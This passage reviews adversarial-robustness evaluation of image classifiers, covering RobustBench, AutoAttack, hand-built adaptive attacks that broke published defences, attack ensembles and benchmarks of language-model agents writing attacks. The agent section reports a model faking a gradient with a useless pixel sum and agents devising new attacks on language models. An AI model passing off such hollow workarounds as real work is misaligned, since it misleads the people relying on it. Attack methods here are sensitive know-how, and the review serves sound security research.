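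The leaderboard shows its reliability warning for the neural ODE but for neither MeanSparse network. If models were ranked by AutoAttack accuracy alone, the neural ODE would have led from 2021 until 2024, and MeanSparse would lead now. First place therefore depends on the outside attacks that RobustBench invites.

### Few new entries

*VanillaBench* counted 186 robust networks across four of the rankings in July 2026, up from about 100 in 2021. The main CIFAR-10 ranking grew from 63 to 98. The rankings for harder datasets grew faster, from 14 to 38 for CIFAR-100 and from 6 to 30 for ImageNet.

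None of the 186 is newer than 2024. In the main CIFAR-10 ranking, ten networks come from papers published in 2024 and four from 2023. The maintainers were still updating the code in March 2025 and released a new version of the package that April.

Research on robust classifiers has continued, but recent work often doesn't reach the leaderboard. Cost may be one reason, since setting a new record now takes an enormous training run. Wang (2026), who worked with a single consumer graphics card, adapted other teams' trained networks in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* because he couldn't afford to train his own from scratch.

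### Shortened and altered tests

Researchers often say they used AutoAttack when they ran only part of it. Gowal and colleagues did this as early as 2020. They kept Auto-PGD with both of its loss functions, dropped FAB and Square Attack, and added their own attack, which targets every wrong class. Their version was slightly stronger than the official one on ordinary adversarially trained networks. It reduced the robust accuracy of Carmon's network to 59.47%, compared with 59.53% for the official version, and that of Rice's to 53.38%, compared with 53.42%. But it had no gradient-free attack to expose masked gradients.

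Later changes mostly made the test cheaper. Bartoldson and colleagues used 40-step PGD for their scaling curves, which gives figures about one point higher than AutoAttack, and saved the full test for their best networks. Wang made three cuts:

- He dropped FAB, because it was much less effective than the other attacks on the networks he tested.
- He reduced the number of attack steps from 100 to 40.
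- He used a fixed quarter of the CIFAR test pictures, or 2,500.

He cites the code by Bartoldson and colleagues as the precedent for the first two.

Wang estimates that his scores are about half a point higher than RobustBench's. On the four CIFAR-10 networks he re-tested, the difference ranges from near zero to 0.6 points. Dropping FAB is easy to defend, since Melis and colleagues found that it added almost nothing on similar networks. The smaller sample matters more, because at 74% accuracy the choice of 2,500 pictures alone gives a standard error of about 0.9 points, twice that of the full test set.

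Wang argues that his comparisons are still fair because every network faced the same settings. That is reasonable for networks of the same kind, but his method is another addition to already trained networks. It classifies a picture by how close its internal features are to a typical example of each class, and in his test it raised the score of the network by Bartoldson and colleagues from 74.1% to 76.4%. He recognizes that the design masks gradients, so he sensibly also computed adversarial examples on smoother substitutes and ran Square Attack. But the full AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of three earlier additions of this type, so the 76.4% needs to be tested with an independent adaptive attack before anyone compares it with the leaderboard.

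RobustBench doesn't admit randomized classifiers, so its rankings leave out some high scores. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) report 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, more than any network on the leaderboard. Their classifier starts from a random internal state, so they used AutoAttack's "rand" setting and ran Square Attack separately. They cite RobustBench's scores only as context.

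## Whether robustness testing can be automated

In early 2020, two research groups reached different conclusions about automatic testing. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences and concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". A few weeks later, Croce and Hein published AutoAttack, which tests defences automatically.

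The two positions overlap. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a "minimal test" for new defences and didn't claim it was the ultimate attack. Tramèr and colleagues accepted existing attacks as a sanity check, but wanted papers to focus on adaptive attacks and put the results of other attacks in an appendix.

Their main argument is that for any given attack, someone can build a defence that blocks it without being robust. For example, a developer could round an undefended network's logits to very fine steps. This would mask the gradients and stop PGD, but an attacker could still estimate the gradients by comparing the outputs for slightly different pictures. Running several different attacks, as AutoAttack does, makes such a defence more likely to be caught but doesn't guarantee it.

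Croce and Hein's case rests on how badly people test their own defences, and the thirteen-defence study strengthens it. According to Tramèr and colleagues, nearly all of the papers had already tried adaptive attacks, and none of those attacks was good enough. ("Nearly all" is generous, because the detailed chapters mention three papers without any.)

### The thirteen-defence study

Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that each illustrated a different idea and had appeared at a leading conference (ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS). Twelve protect image classifiers, and one detects adversarial audio in speech recognition.

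For each defence, the team read the paper and looked for reasons why the inventors' own attacks might have failed. They then studied the source code, wrote down hypotheses and tested them with simple experiments. They used the results to choose a loss function and a way to maximize it, and repeated the process until the attack worked. They also described the attempts that failed, because earlier papers had usually shown only the final attack, not how it was found. Twelve of the thirteen teams of inventors replied and confirmed the results.

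One of the defences, by Roth and colleagues, tries to detect adversarial examples by adding random noise to a picture. Call the predicted class's logit minus the logit of another class i its lead over i. For every other class, the detector computes

score(i) = lead on the picture itself − average lead after adding noise

and rejects the picture if any score is too high. The idea is that noise hardly affects ordinary pictures but disrupts adversarial ones.

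Suppose noise lowers an ordinary picture's lead from 8 to 7, giving it a score of 1. An attack that stops just past the decision boundary might produce a lead of 0.5, which noise lowers to −4 because the original class is ahead again, for a score of 4.5. PGD goes much further past the boundary and might produce a lead of 30, which noise lowers to 20, for a score of 10. The detector can reject both adversarial pictures, and Roth and colleagues reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks at 8/255. They had also tried PGD with gradients averaged over the noise, which makes the lead more stable but still leaves it abnormally large.

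Tramèr and colleagues realized that they needed adversarial examples with ordinary leads. They took an unaltered picture x* from another class and used PGD to make the logits of the attacked picture x′ match it:

minimize ‖ z(x′) − z(x*) ‖²

This always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the attacks. A much slower version of the detector, with ten sources of noise, caught 10%. When the team also averaged over the noise during the attack, the detector caught none, so it rejected ordinary pictures more often than adversarial ones.

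AutoAttack can't do this because it searches only for wrong answers and doesn't account for detectors. Five of the thirteen defences include a detector.

### Three recurring mistakes

In several papers, the attack's loss function could rise without bringing the attack closer to success. Yin and colleagues trained a separate detector for each class. Their classifier chooses the class whose detector gives the highest score, and rejects the picture if even that score is low. Tramèr and colleagues had expected this defence to survive their attacks, since its inventors "seemed to have done everything right". To test it, Yin and colleagues had maximized the highest score among the wrong classes, but an attack can do that by raising every score equally, which leaves the answer unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted each wrong class in turn, first getting the classifier to choose it and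 then raising its score. With the detectors set to reject 5% of ordinary pictures, robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, which is lower than with standard adversarial training.

Another common mistake was to attack every part of a complicated defence at once. A classifier by Li and colleagues uses three networks and adds up four terms to get each class's logit. Tramèr and colleagues found that only one of the terms differed much between classes. Attacking that term alone cut the classifier's accuracy to below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. They also found that the MNIST classifier, which is randomized, got unaltered pictures wrong 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same picture repeatedly until the classifier got it wrong.

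Some attacks had stopped too early. Pang and colleagues (2019) reported 48.4% robust accuracy for an ensemble of networks at a budget of 0.01, using only ten PGD steps. Tripling the step size lowered this to 26%. Accuracy then fell to 20% with 50 steps, 10% with 250 steps and 7% with three attempts per picture. A different attack, which starts from a misclassified picture and moves along the decision boundary towards the original, reduced it to zero.

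This last example favours automation. Running PGD for longer with a better step size doesn't require understanding the ensemble, and Auto-PGD chooses the step size automatically. AutoAttack also reduced the accuracy under attack of an ensemble from the same paper to zero.

### k-Winners-Take-All

Both groups tested k-Winners-Take-All, the defence by Xiao and colleagues whose output jumps. It replaces the usual activation function with one that compares all the values in a layer:

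output(j) = y(j) if y(j) is one of the k largest values in the layer, otherwise 0

Suppose a layer has the values 5.0, 4.9, 2.0 and 1.0 and keeps only the largest (k = 1). It passes on 5.0, 0, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the picture raises the 4.9 to 5.1, the layer passes on 0, 5.1, 0 and 0, and everything computed from it changes abruptly. Xiao and colleagues designed the function to make gradients useless. The version with the best published results keeps a tenth of the values in each layer.

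Xiao and colleagues also ran a black-box test. They computed adversarial examples on a separately trained copy of the network, then tried them on the defended network. They called this the strongest black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues disagreed, because two networks with the same design can differ greatly inside if their training starts from different random weights. They estimated that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. Xiao and colleagues had not tried an attack that queries the defended network directly.

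The full AutoAttack ensemble reduced one defense's robust accuracy from a published 52.4% to 18.50%, and most of that drop came from one of its attacks, Square Attack. When Croce and colleagues later ran Square Attack with 30 random restarts instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.40%.

Tramèr and colleagues began with PGD, using 400 steps where the inventors had used 20 to 40. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. To see why, they plotted how the logits changed as they altered a picture by up to 0.1%. Even over that tiny range, the logits alternated between flat stretches and sudden jumps. The gradient describes only the current stretch, so it gives no information about the next jump.

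They therefore estimated the average slope over a wider region, using 20,000 random points around the picture at each of 100 steps. This takes 2 million gradient computations per picture, hundreds of times more work than AutoAttack does on any picture. The attack reduced the accuracy under attack of an ordinary network with k-Winners-Take-All from a published 13.1% to 0%, and that of an adversarially trained one from 50.0% to 0.16%.

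Networks of the same design keep more than 40% accuracy under attack after standard adversarial training. Adding k-Winners-Take-All therefore removed robustness that the training would have provided. Tramèr and colleagues found the same problem in several other combined defences. If the attack that generates the training examples is too weak to find real adversarial examples, the network doesn't learn to resist them.

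The two groups tested different networks, so the gap between 7.40% and 0.16% may not be due to the attacks alone. But the case supports part of each view. AutoAttack refuted the published claim without anyone having to work out how the defence operated. However, its score of 18.50% was a poor estimate of the network's robustness. To get a better one, a person had to notice that only one attack was working and give that attack more time.

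### The defences that both groups tested

Four of the thirteen defences also appear in the AutoAttack study. One of them, ME-Net by Yang and colleagues, discards random pixels and reconstructs the picture before classifying it. The published figures here are the ones that Croce and Hein compared with AutoAttack:

| Defence | Published | AutoAttack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | 52.4% | 18.50% | 0.16% |
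| Ensemble by Pang and colleagues (2019) | 30.4% | 0.00% | 0% |
| Network by Pang and colleagues (2020) | 31.4% | 0.00% | under 0.5% |
| ME-Net | 40.8% | 18.2% | 13% to 15% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 52.8% | 26.3% | 32% |

The comparison is rough because the networks sometimes differ and Tramèr and colleagues used a smaller budget for the ensemble. Still, AutoAttack did about as well as the hand-designed attacks on most of these defences and better on one. Tramèr and colleagues wrote that AutoAttack had only partly succeeded on two of the four defences where their own attacks had succeeded completely, but Croce and Hein's published figures show such a gap only for k-Winners-Take-All.

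Manual analysis and AutoAttack both broke the 2020 defence by Pang and colleagues. Tramèr and colleagues found that the network's logits were very unusual, with the largest near 0 and the rest near −200. They worked out that the network compares a picture's internal features with a fixed target for each class, and they attacked the distance to each target directly. AutoAttack didn't need this analysis because its DLR loss doesn't depend on the scale of the logits.

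These four defences are a favourable sample for AutoAttack, however, since they leave out all the detectors.

### Defences that work on the picture first

RobustBench excludes randomized classifiers and those that run an optimization loop, which rules out many defences that process a picture before classifying it. Purification defences such as ME-Net try to remove an attacker's changes from the picture.

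Yang and colleagues had tested ME-Net much more thoroughly than most, but their attacks didn't average the gradient over the random choice of pixels. Tramèr and colleagues reproduced the strongest of these attacks, which left 35% accuracy without adversarial training and 50% with it. Averaging the gradient over 40 random choices at each step lowered these figures to 15% and 32%.

They then removed the purification step and attacked the underlying network alone, which kept about 10% accuracy. An ordinary network would keep a little less, so training on damaged and reconstructed pictures seems to have made this one slightly robust. Most of the apparent protection had come from randomness that the earlier attacks handled badly.

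Another defence, Mixup Inference by Pang and colleagues, blends each picture with other randomly chosen pictures and averages the logits. The original picture makes up 60% of each blend, so blending also shrinks the attacker's changes. Pang and colleagues reported about 57% accuracy under an adaptive attack, compared with 42.5% for the same network without blending. Their attack averaged the changes from several separate attacks. Tramèr and colleagues instead included the blending in every gradient step, and accuracy fell to 43.9%, which removed almost all of the gain.

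Other defences run an optimization procedure on each new picture. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) tested a range of these defences with attacks designed for each one. None was significantly more robust than an ordinary fixed classifier. Some weakened the underlying network and also required more computation for every picture. The researchers still considered the approach promising, and they extended the 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues with specific steps for testing it.

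### Ensemble everything everywhere

In 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere". It makes several copies of a picture at different resolutions, adds noise and other random changes, and gives them all to the network together. Several layers of the network then each produce their own scores for the classes, and a function called CrossMax combines them:

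1. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores.
2. For each class, it subtracts the highest remaining score that any layer gives it.
3. It uses the third-highest result for each class as that class's final score.

The inventors used AutoAttack and reported 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, both at 8/255 and without adversarial training. Their more unusual evidence was that a blank image, changed without limit to raise the score for "cat", developed cat-like features. Researchers had previously seen this in robust networks, and it suggested that the gradients were meaningful.

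Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, tested the claim. The team brought together both sides of the 2020 disagreement, including Carlini and Tramèr as well as Croce and Hein. They trained networks with the inventors' public code and attacked 100 test pictures for each dataset, averaging over ten runs:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
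|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, computed on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more computation and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Auto-PGD, adapted to this defence | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Best of the adapted PGD and Auto-PGD attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

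(The inventors' 72% came from a larger network that they had not released.)

On CIFAR-10, the biggest improvement came when the researchers replaced CrossMax with a simple average while computing the attack. AutoAttack does not search a network for parts to replace. Once the researchers had made this change and averaged over the randomness, Auto-PGD did almost as well as the hand-tuned attack. The human work was mainly identifying what was blocking the attack.

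A simpler check would have exposed the problem beforehand. An evaluator can retrain the network's last layer so that every test picture is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then run the original attack on the retrained network. A sound attack should succeed nearly every time. The inventors' attack succeeded on only 60% of the pictures, so it was too weak to support their claim.

Zhang and colleagues also made a mistake. The first version of their report, by four members of the later team, used an attack with several stages. At each stage, the code measured the change against the previous stage's output instead of the original picture, so some changes were up to ten times as large as the budget allowed. Fort found the error, and the team thanked him in the corrected report. The researchers now recommend saving the finished adversarial examples and checking them with a separate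 program. Such errors are more likely in custom attacks than in a widely used tool, because far fewer people examine the code.

Breaking a defence now seems to take more persistence than invention. Tramèr and colleagues used only known techniques in 2020, and Zhang and colleagues say their attack did too. This makes automation look more feasible, since a computer can try known techniques in many combinations.

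### Searching for an attack

Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, built a tool to do this. The researchers, at ETH Zurich and the Swiss company LatticeFlow, called it Adaptive AutoAttack. (The 2022 attack with nearly the same name is a different method.) They broke earlier adaptive attacks down into reusable parts:

- Eight basic attacks, including PGD, Auto-PGD, FAB and Square Attack, with their settings.
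- Changes to the network that make it easier to attack, such as deleting a layer or substituting a smooth approximation when computing gradients.
- Different loss functions, with or without a target class.

The tool first looks for a change to the network that helps the attack. It runs Auto-PGD with each possible approximation and deletion, and keeps the version that works best. It uses this altered network only to produce adversarial examples, which it then tests on the original network.

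Next it builds a sequence of attacks one at a time. It tries many combinations of attack, settings and loss on a small sample of pictures, using the results so far to decide what to try next. It keeps the best quarter of the combinations, doubles the number of pictures and repeats until one attack is left. As in AutoAttack, the next search uses only the pictures on which the earlier attacks failed.

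Yao and colleagues compared the tool with AutoAttack on 24 defences. It found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples on ten of them, and did about as well or slightly better on the other 14. The search deliberately includes old and weak attacks, because a weak attack sometimes gets past a detector that would flag a stronger one.

This is good evidence that software can do part of the work of adapting an attack. But the tool can only combine parts it has been given, and Yao and colleagues considered truly new attacks out of reach for automatic methods at the time. The tool's rules are also fairly rigid. For example, it can delete a layer only if the layer's input and output have the same size. It therefore couldn't delete CrossMax, which turns several sets of scores into one, and would have had to learn a workable substitute.

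### Language models as attackers

A language model can read a defence's code and write a new attack for it instead of choosing one from a fixed list. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures how well this works. The team includes Carlini and Tramèr, who wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks couldn't be automated, and Debenedetti, one of RobustBench's developers.

They started with more than 600,000 research papers and narrowed them down to 211 varied defences with public code. Most of the code no longer ran, even after hours of work, which left 51 working implementations from 46 papers. For comparison, they added 24 defences with short, readable code from an online course.

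An agent, meaning a language model that can run code and use other tools, receives the defence's code, 1,000 pictures and a perturbation budget, and must return altered versions of the pictures. The benchmark counts a defence as broken if accuracy falls below half its clean accuracy, which is its accuracy on unaltered pictures. Meeting this standard is easier than finding a defence's true robustness. AutoAttack's result on k-Winners-Take-All would count as a break, although the accuracy it measured was well above the lowest known for that defence. Some defences may be impossible to break by this standard. The adversarially trained network by Mądry and colleagues, for instance, keeps slightly more than half its clean accuracy under AutoAttack.

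Carlini and colleagues divided the task into four steps. These are the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on real research code in their first tests:

| Step | Defences completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the classifier on a picture | 31 |
| Obtain a gradient | 22 |
| Carry out a one-step attack | 13 |
| Break the defence with a many-step attack | 11 |

Many failures had little to do with robustness. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow software library, because the models kept calling functions that version didn't have. Other failures were the same ones that had misled human researchers. In one case, the model got around a missing gradient by writing code that returned the sum of the picture's pixels, which is useless for an attack. When a defence masked its gradients, the model never correctly identified a fix. Even giving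 a model a published attack on the same defence didn't help much.

The conference version, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), reported better results a few months later. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences. A combination of agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the course exercises. The difference suggests that messy code was a bigger obstacle than devising the attacks.

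These figures probably understate what current agents can do, because they date from mid-2025 and the models tested are now several generations old. *Claudini* (2026) supports this, although it concerns attacks on language models instead of image classifiers. It reports that agents designed new white-box attack algorithms that clearly outperformed more than 30 existing ones, with no human involved in the search. The agents did much worse without a library of earlier attacks to build on, but human experts also rely on earlier attacks, as the thirteen-defence study shows.

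The 2020 claim has held up for fixed tests. AutoAttack still overestimated the robustness of a new defence by about 50 points in 2024, and developers can always build another defence that it handles badly. But Tramèr and colleagues also wrote that no automated tool, however sophisticated, could evaluate a defence comprehensively. That now looks doubtful, because an agent can form a hypothesis about a defence, test it and change its attack, as the researchers did. Someone could build a defence that defeats a particular agent, but they could also build one that defeats a particular human expert.

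An agent's failure to break a defence still gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Agents would also be an awkward replacement for AutoAttack on a leaderboard, because the result would depend on the agent's underlying model, its instructions and how long it ran. They fit more easily into the role RobustBench already gives outside attackers.

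## What a single robust accuracy score leaves out

Even a perfect attack would measure only how well a network resists one kind of change, up to one size. Critics doubt that such changes resemble a real attack. They also object to ranking networks at one size limit, and to reporting robustness without saying how much it reduced ordinary accuracy.

### Whether the attack is realistic

In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) argue that AutoAttack at 8/255 is unrealistically strong because it alters images so heavily that simple software can detect them. They trained a 28-layer CIFAR-10 network without robust training, attacked it with AutoAttack and five other methods, and then tried to detect the attacked images.

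Their detector describes each picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad changes in brightness down to fine grain. For one colour channel X of N × N pixels, the strength of the wave with frequencies l and k is

strength(l, k) = | sum over m and n of X(m, n) · e^(−2πi(lm + kn)/N) |

An attack's changes look like scattered specks in the picture but show up clearly in these strengths. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, learns from examples to recognize the changes there.

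AutoAttack fooled the network on every picture, and the detector caught all of the attacked pictures. DeepFool, the 2016 attack on which FAB builds, also fooled the network every time, but the detector flagged only 47% of its pictures, about what guessing would give. If the test set was evenly split between attacked and unaltered pictures, the published scores imply that the detector also wrongly flagged about 42% of the unaltered pictures in the DeepFool test and about 8% in the AutoAttack test.

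The contrast is partly due to the attacks' different purposes. AutoAttack tests whether an adversarial example exists within the budget, so using less than the full budget has no benefit. DeepFool searches for a small change and stops at the first wrong answer. An ordinary network starts to fail after tiny changes, so 8/255 is far more than an attacker needs. FAB also searches for small changes, but it runs third, and Auto-PGD had probably fooled this network on nearly every picture before FAB ran.

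Lorenz and colleagues anticipated this reply and repeated the test with smaller budgets. The table gives their results on ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. The last column shows results for a second detector, which looks for the same kind of mark in the network's internal features.

| Attack | Pictures that fool the network | Fool it and escape the input-only detector | Fool it and escape the feature detector |
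|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, 8/255 | 100% | 4.3% | 0% |
| AutoAttack, 4/255 | 100% | 19.3% | 0% |
| AutoAttack, 2/255 | 100% | 40.0% | 3.0% |
| AutoAttack, 1/255 | 99.95% | 54.6% | 5.7% |
| AutoAttack, 0.5/255 | 98.4% | 54.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 48.3% | 52.7% |

At 1/255, AutoAttack evades the input-only detector slightly more often than DeepFool does, so the detector was mostly reacting to the size of the change. The feature detector still catches most of AutoAttack's pictures at half a colour step, but it does no better than guessing against DeepFool. This is probably because Auto-PGD keeps altering the picture after the network has given a wrong answer, which makes the internal features look abnormal. A smaller budget helps AutoAttack less on CIFAR-10, where at 1/255 only 56% of its pictures fool the network, and 15% both fool the network and evade the input-only detector.

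Nobody attacked the detectors, however. An attacker who knows that a defence includes a detector will try to get past the detector too, as Tramèr and colleagues did with the noise-based detector in their 2020 study. The 0% figure shows only that the detector works against an attack that ignores it. The choice of network also matters. The leading networks on RobustBench still classify most pictures correctly at 8/255, so an attacker can't avoid detection on them just by switching to a tiny change.

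Lorenz and colleagues also warn that results on small images may not hold for larger ones. On ImageNet with a budget of 8/255, the input-only detector missed 11% of AutoAttack's images at 32 × 32 pixels and 0.7% at 128 × 128. But RobustBench uses a budget of 4/255 for ImageNet, and at that budget the share missed fell only from 27% to 17%.

The score is still a poor guide to safety in real use. A network that resists faint changes to every pixel may fail when someone sticks a conspicuous patch on an object, because the patch changes some pixels by more than this ℓ∞ budget allows. *VanillaBench* also cautions that models may rank differently on corrupted images, or on images unlike the training data, than they do under AutoAttack.

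### Curves instead of single scores

A robustness curve shows robust accuracy at every budget instead of one. To draw it, an evaluator estimates d(x), the size of the smallest change that makes the network misclassify picture x. Then

robust accuracy at ε = share of pictures with d(x) > ε

Suppose network A has distances of 0, 2, 5, 9 and 12 colour steps on five pictures, where 0 means it gets the unaltered picture wrong. Network B has distances of 0, 6, 7, 7 and 7. B leads in robust accuracy by 80% to 60% at a budget of 4 steps, but A leads by 40% to 0% at 8 steps. Dong and colleagues drew curves of accuracy against budget in 2019, but left readers to compare them by eye.

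Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, turned the comparison into a number, at first for ranking attacks. They run many attacks on the same network and keep the smallest distance that any of them finds for each picture:

d*(x) = minimum over all attacks a of dₐ(x)

The curve drawn from these distances is the attack frontier, the lowest curve that the whole pool of attacks can produce. An attack's optimality depends on how close its own curve comes:

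optimality = ( C · E − area under the attack's curve ) / ( C · E − area under the frontier )

C is the network's clean accuracy and E is the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. If C is 0.9 and E is 20 colour steps, C · E is 18. With an area of 6 under the frontier and 6.6 under the attack's curve, the attack scores (18 − 6.6)/(18 − 6) = 11.4/12, or 95%. A score of 100% means that no other attack in the pool did better on any picture, but a better attack may exist outside the pool, so the frontier is only an upper bound on the true curve.

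Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, with at most 2,000 network passes per picture. No attack averaged 100%, which supports AutoAttack's use of several. In the ℓ∞ norm, Auto-PGD with a targeted loss scored highest, at 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on ImageNet. Scores also depended heavily on the implementation. In the ℓ1 norm on CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% with its designers' code and about 26% with the version in a popular attack library. The library version starts from five random points by default instead of one, so it used up its passes too soon. Someone who takes a well-known attack from a library may therefore be running a much weaker test than they expect.

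### Ensembles that approximate the frontier

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) used the same measure to build sets of attacks that could replace AutoAttack. The pool contains seven methods that look for the smallest successful change. One is a version of Auto-PGD that adjusts the budget as it runs, shrinking it after a success and enlarging it after a failure.

A simple algorithm decides how many passes each method gets. It starts with none and considers every possible increase, then chooses the one with the largest

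( new average optimality − old average optimality ) / added passes

and repeats this until the total reaches 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per picture. The researchers chose the allocations on 17 robust networks and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 pictures for each. This is how the largest ensembles compared with AutoAttack on the 13 test networks:

| Norm | Networks where the ensemble was at least as strong over the whole curve | Networks where it was at least as strong at the usual budget | Average robust accuracy at the usual budget, compared with AutoAttack |
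|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

Lower accuracy means a stronger attack, so AutoAttack remains slightly better for ℓ∞ ranking at a fixed budget, which is what most researchers use it for. Over the whole ℓ∞ curve, it falls short by less than one percentage point of optimality on every test network. Some of that gap may come from the method of comparison. AutoAttack gives one point per run, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and joined the points with straight lines. Wherever the true curve falls below these lines, AutoAttack looks weaker than it is.

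The ℓ2 result also needs caution, because none of the 13 test networks had been trained for ℓ2 robustness. On the study's five CIFAR-10 networks that had been, the largest ensemble and AutoAttack agree to within 0.1 points, though all five were among the 17 networks used to build the ensembles. AutoAttack seems to miss more when the network was not trained for robustness in the norm being tested.

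The ensembles take a fixed number of passes, while AutoAttack stops on a picture as soon as it succeeds and averaged at most about 7,000 passes per picture on the test networks. But an ensemble produces a whole curve in one run, and an evaluator can start with 4,000 passes and continue only if the result is close. More passes can only lower a curve, so if a new network's curve after 4,000 passes is already below an established network's curve after 12,000, finishing the test can't reverse their order. A different attack could still reverse it by lowering the established network's curve.

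The pool contains no black-box attacks, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that it can't faithfully test defences with masked gradients. So it would be a risky replacement for AutoAttack when testing a new kind of defence.

### How far the rankings move

Scionis and colleagues ranked networks by AutoAttack at ten budgets to see how much the choice of budget matters. Across those budgets, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places in the ℓ2 norm, and all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two in the ℓ∞ norm.

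Some movement in the ranking is inevitable, because robust accuracy becomes clean accuracy as the budget shrinks to zero. The CIFAR-10 list is also unusually mixed. Only four of its 20 networks were trained for ℓ2 alone, while 12 were trained for ℓ∞. A list of more similar networks would probably be steadier.

A change of order above the usual budget is more troubling, because the official leader is then less accurate against a somewhat stronger attacker. Scionis and colleagues report only one such case in the ℓ∞ norm, between two ImageNet networks, but their other results suggest that there are more. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a network by Wang and colleagues and one by Cui and colleagues both keep 67.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, while one by Gowal and colleagues keeps 66.5%. Measured over the whole curve, Gowal's network leads clearly, so its accuracy probably falls more slowly beyond 8/255.

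The whole-curve ranking uses a second frontier. For each picture, the researchers take the largest distance that any network in the pool achieves, as if one imaginary network combined the strengths of them all. A network's score, the Defense Optimality Index, is

DOI = area under the network's curve / area under the imaginary network's curve

Gowal's network scores 87.7%, Cui's 83.8% and Wang's 83.7%. This score removes the need to choose one ε, but it depends on which networks are in the pool and gives every budget equal weight up to the point where even the imaginary network fails. That range extends well past 8/255, and Bartoldson and colleagues found that some changes at 8/255 already altered what the picture showed. A network can therefore gain credit for resisting changes that would confuse people too. Publishing the curves avoids this problem and lets readers look at the budgets that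 matter for their purpose.

The choice of norm affects the order even more. Gowal's network ranks first of 20 in ℓ∞, 14th in ℓ1 and 16th in ℓ2. A network by Jiang and colleagues, trained for ℓ1, ranks first in ℓ1, third in ℓ2 and 16th in ℓ∞. Networks by Singh and colleagues ranked near the top in all four norms on ImageNet. Broad robustness is therefore possible, but a high rank in one norm is weak evidence of it.

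### The gap to the best known attack

AutoAttack also doesn't indicate how far its result lies above the true robust accuracy, though later attacks can at least show how much it missed. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) describes AutoAE, a method that builds a set of attacks from a pool by repeatedly adding the one that fools the most additional pictures per iteration. Because each new attack tends to add less than the one before, the paper can prove that the set fools at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as many pictures as the best possible set with the same number of iterations. The guarantee covers only the attacks in the pool and the network and pictures used to build the set.

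They built one set for ℓ∞ and one for ℓ2 on fairly weak CIFAR-10 networks, then ran them unchanged on 45 leading defences from RobustBench. The sets produced a new lowest robust accuracy for 29 of the defences, but for 22 of those the drop was less than 0.1 percentage points. The drops were larger on ImageNet, at 0.2 to 1.4 points, and the largest was 3.3 points, on an ℓ2 network by Rice and colleagues.

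AutoAE's most dramatic result is hard to believe. Its developers built a set of attacks specifically for the leading network of the time, by Rebuffi and colleagues, and reported 46.3% robust accuracy, compared with 66.53% under their general set. The special set contained only familiar attacks, with 664 iterations in total. The leaderboard would be badly wrong if this result held, but none of the other tests described here found anything similar.

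One of those tests used BETA, an attack from *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023). The paper starts from a flaw in cross-entropy that is unrelated to vanishing gradients. Suppose a network with ten classes gives the correct class a probability of 0.11 and every other class slightly less. The answer is right, but the loss is 2.2. If the correct class instead has 0.49 and one wrong class has 0.51, the answer is wrong, but the loss is only 0.7. An attack that maximizes cross-entropy would therefore select the first image over the second, even though only the second is an adversarial example.

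BETA instead maximizes the amount by which a wrong class's logit exceeds the correct class's. Carlini and Wagner did this too, but BETA does it separately for each wrong class. If the true maximum is negative for every wrong class, no adversarial example exists, though an attack on a real network can't be sure of reaching that maximum. With 30 steps per class, accuracy under BETA was 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher than under AutoAttack on nine leading CIFAR-10 networks. For Rebuffi's network, accuracy under BETA was 66.75%.

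Several groups using different methods get almost the same robust accuracy for ordinary adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255. This makes a large error in those figures unlikely, though all these methods use gradients and could miss the same adversarial examples.

### What robustness costs in ordinary accuracy

*VanillaBench*, by Niklas Bunzel of the Fraunhofer Institute for Secure Information Technology and TU Darmstadt, compares all 186 robust networks in four of RobustBench's rankings with ordinary networks. RobustBench itself mostly lacks this comparison.

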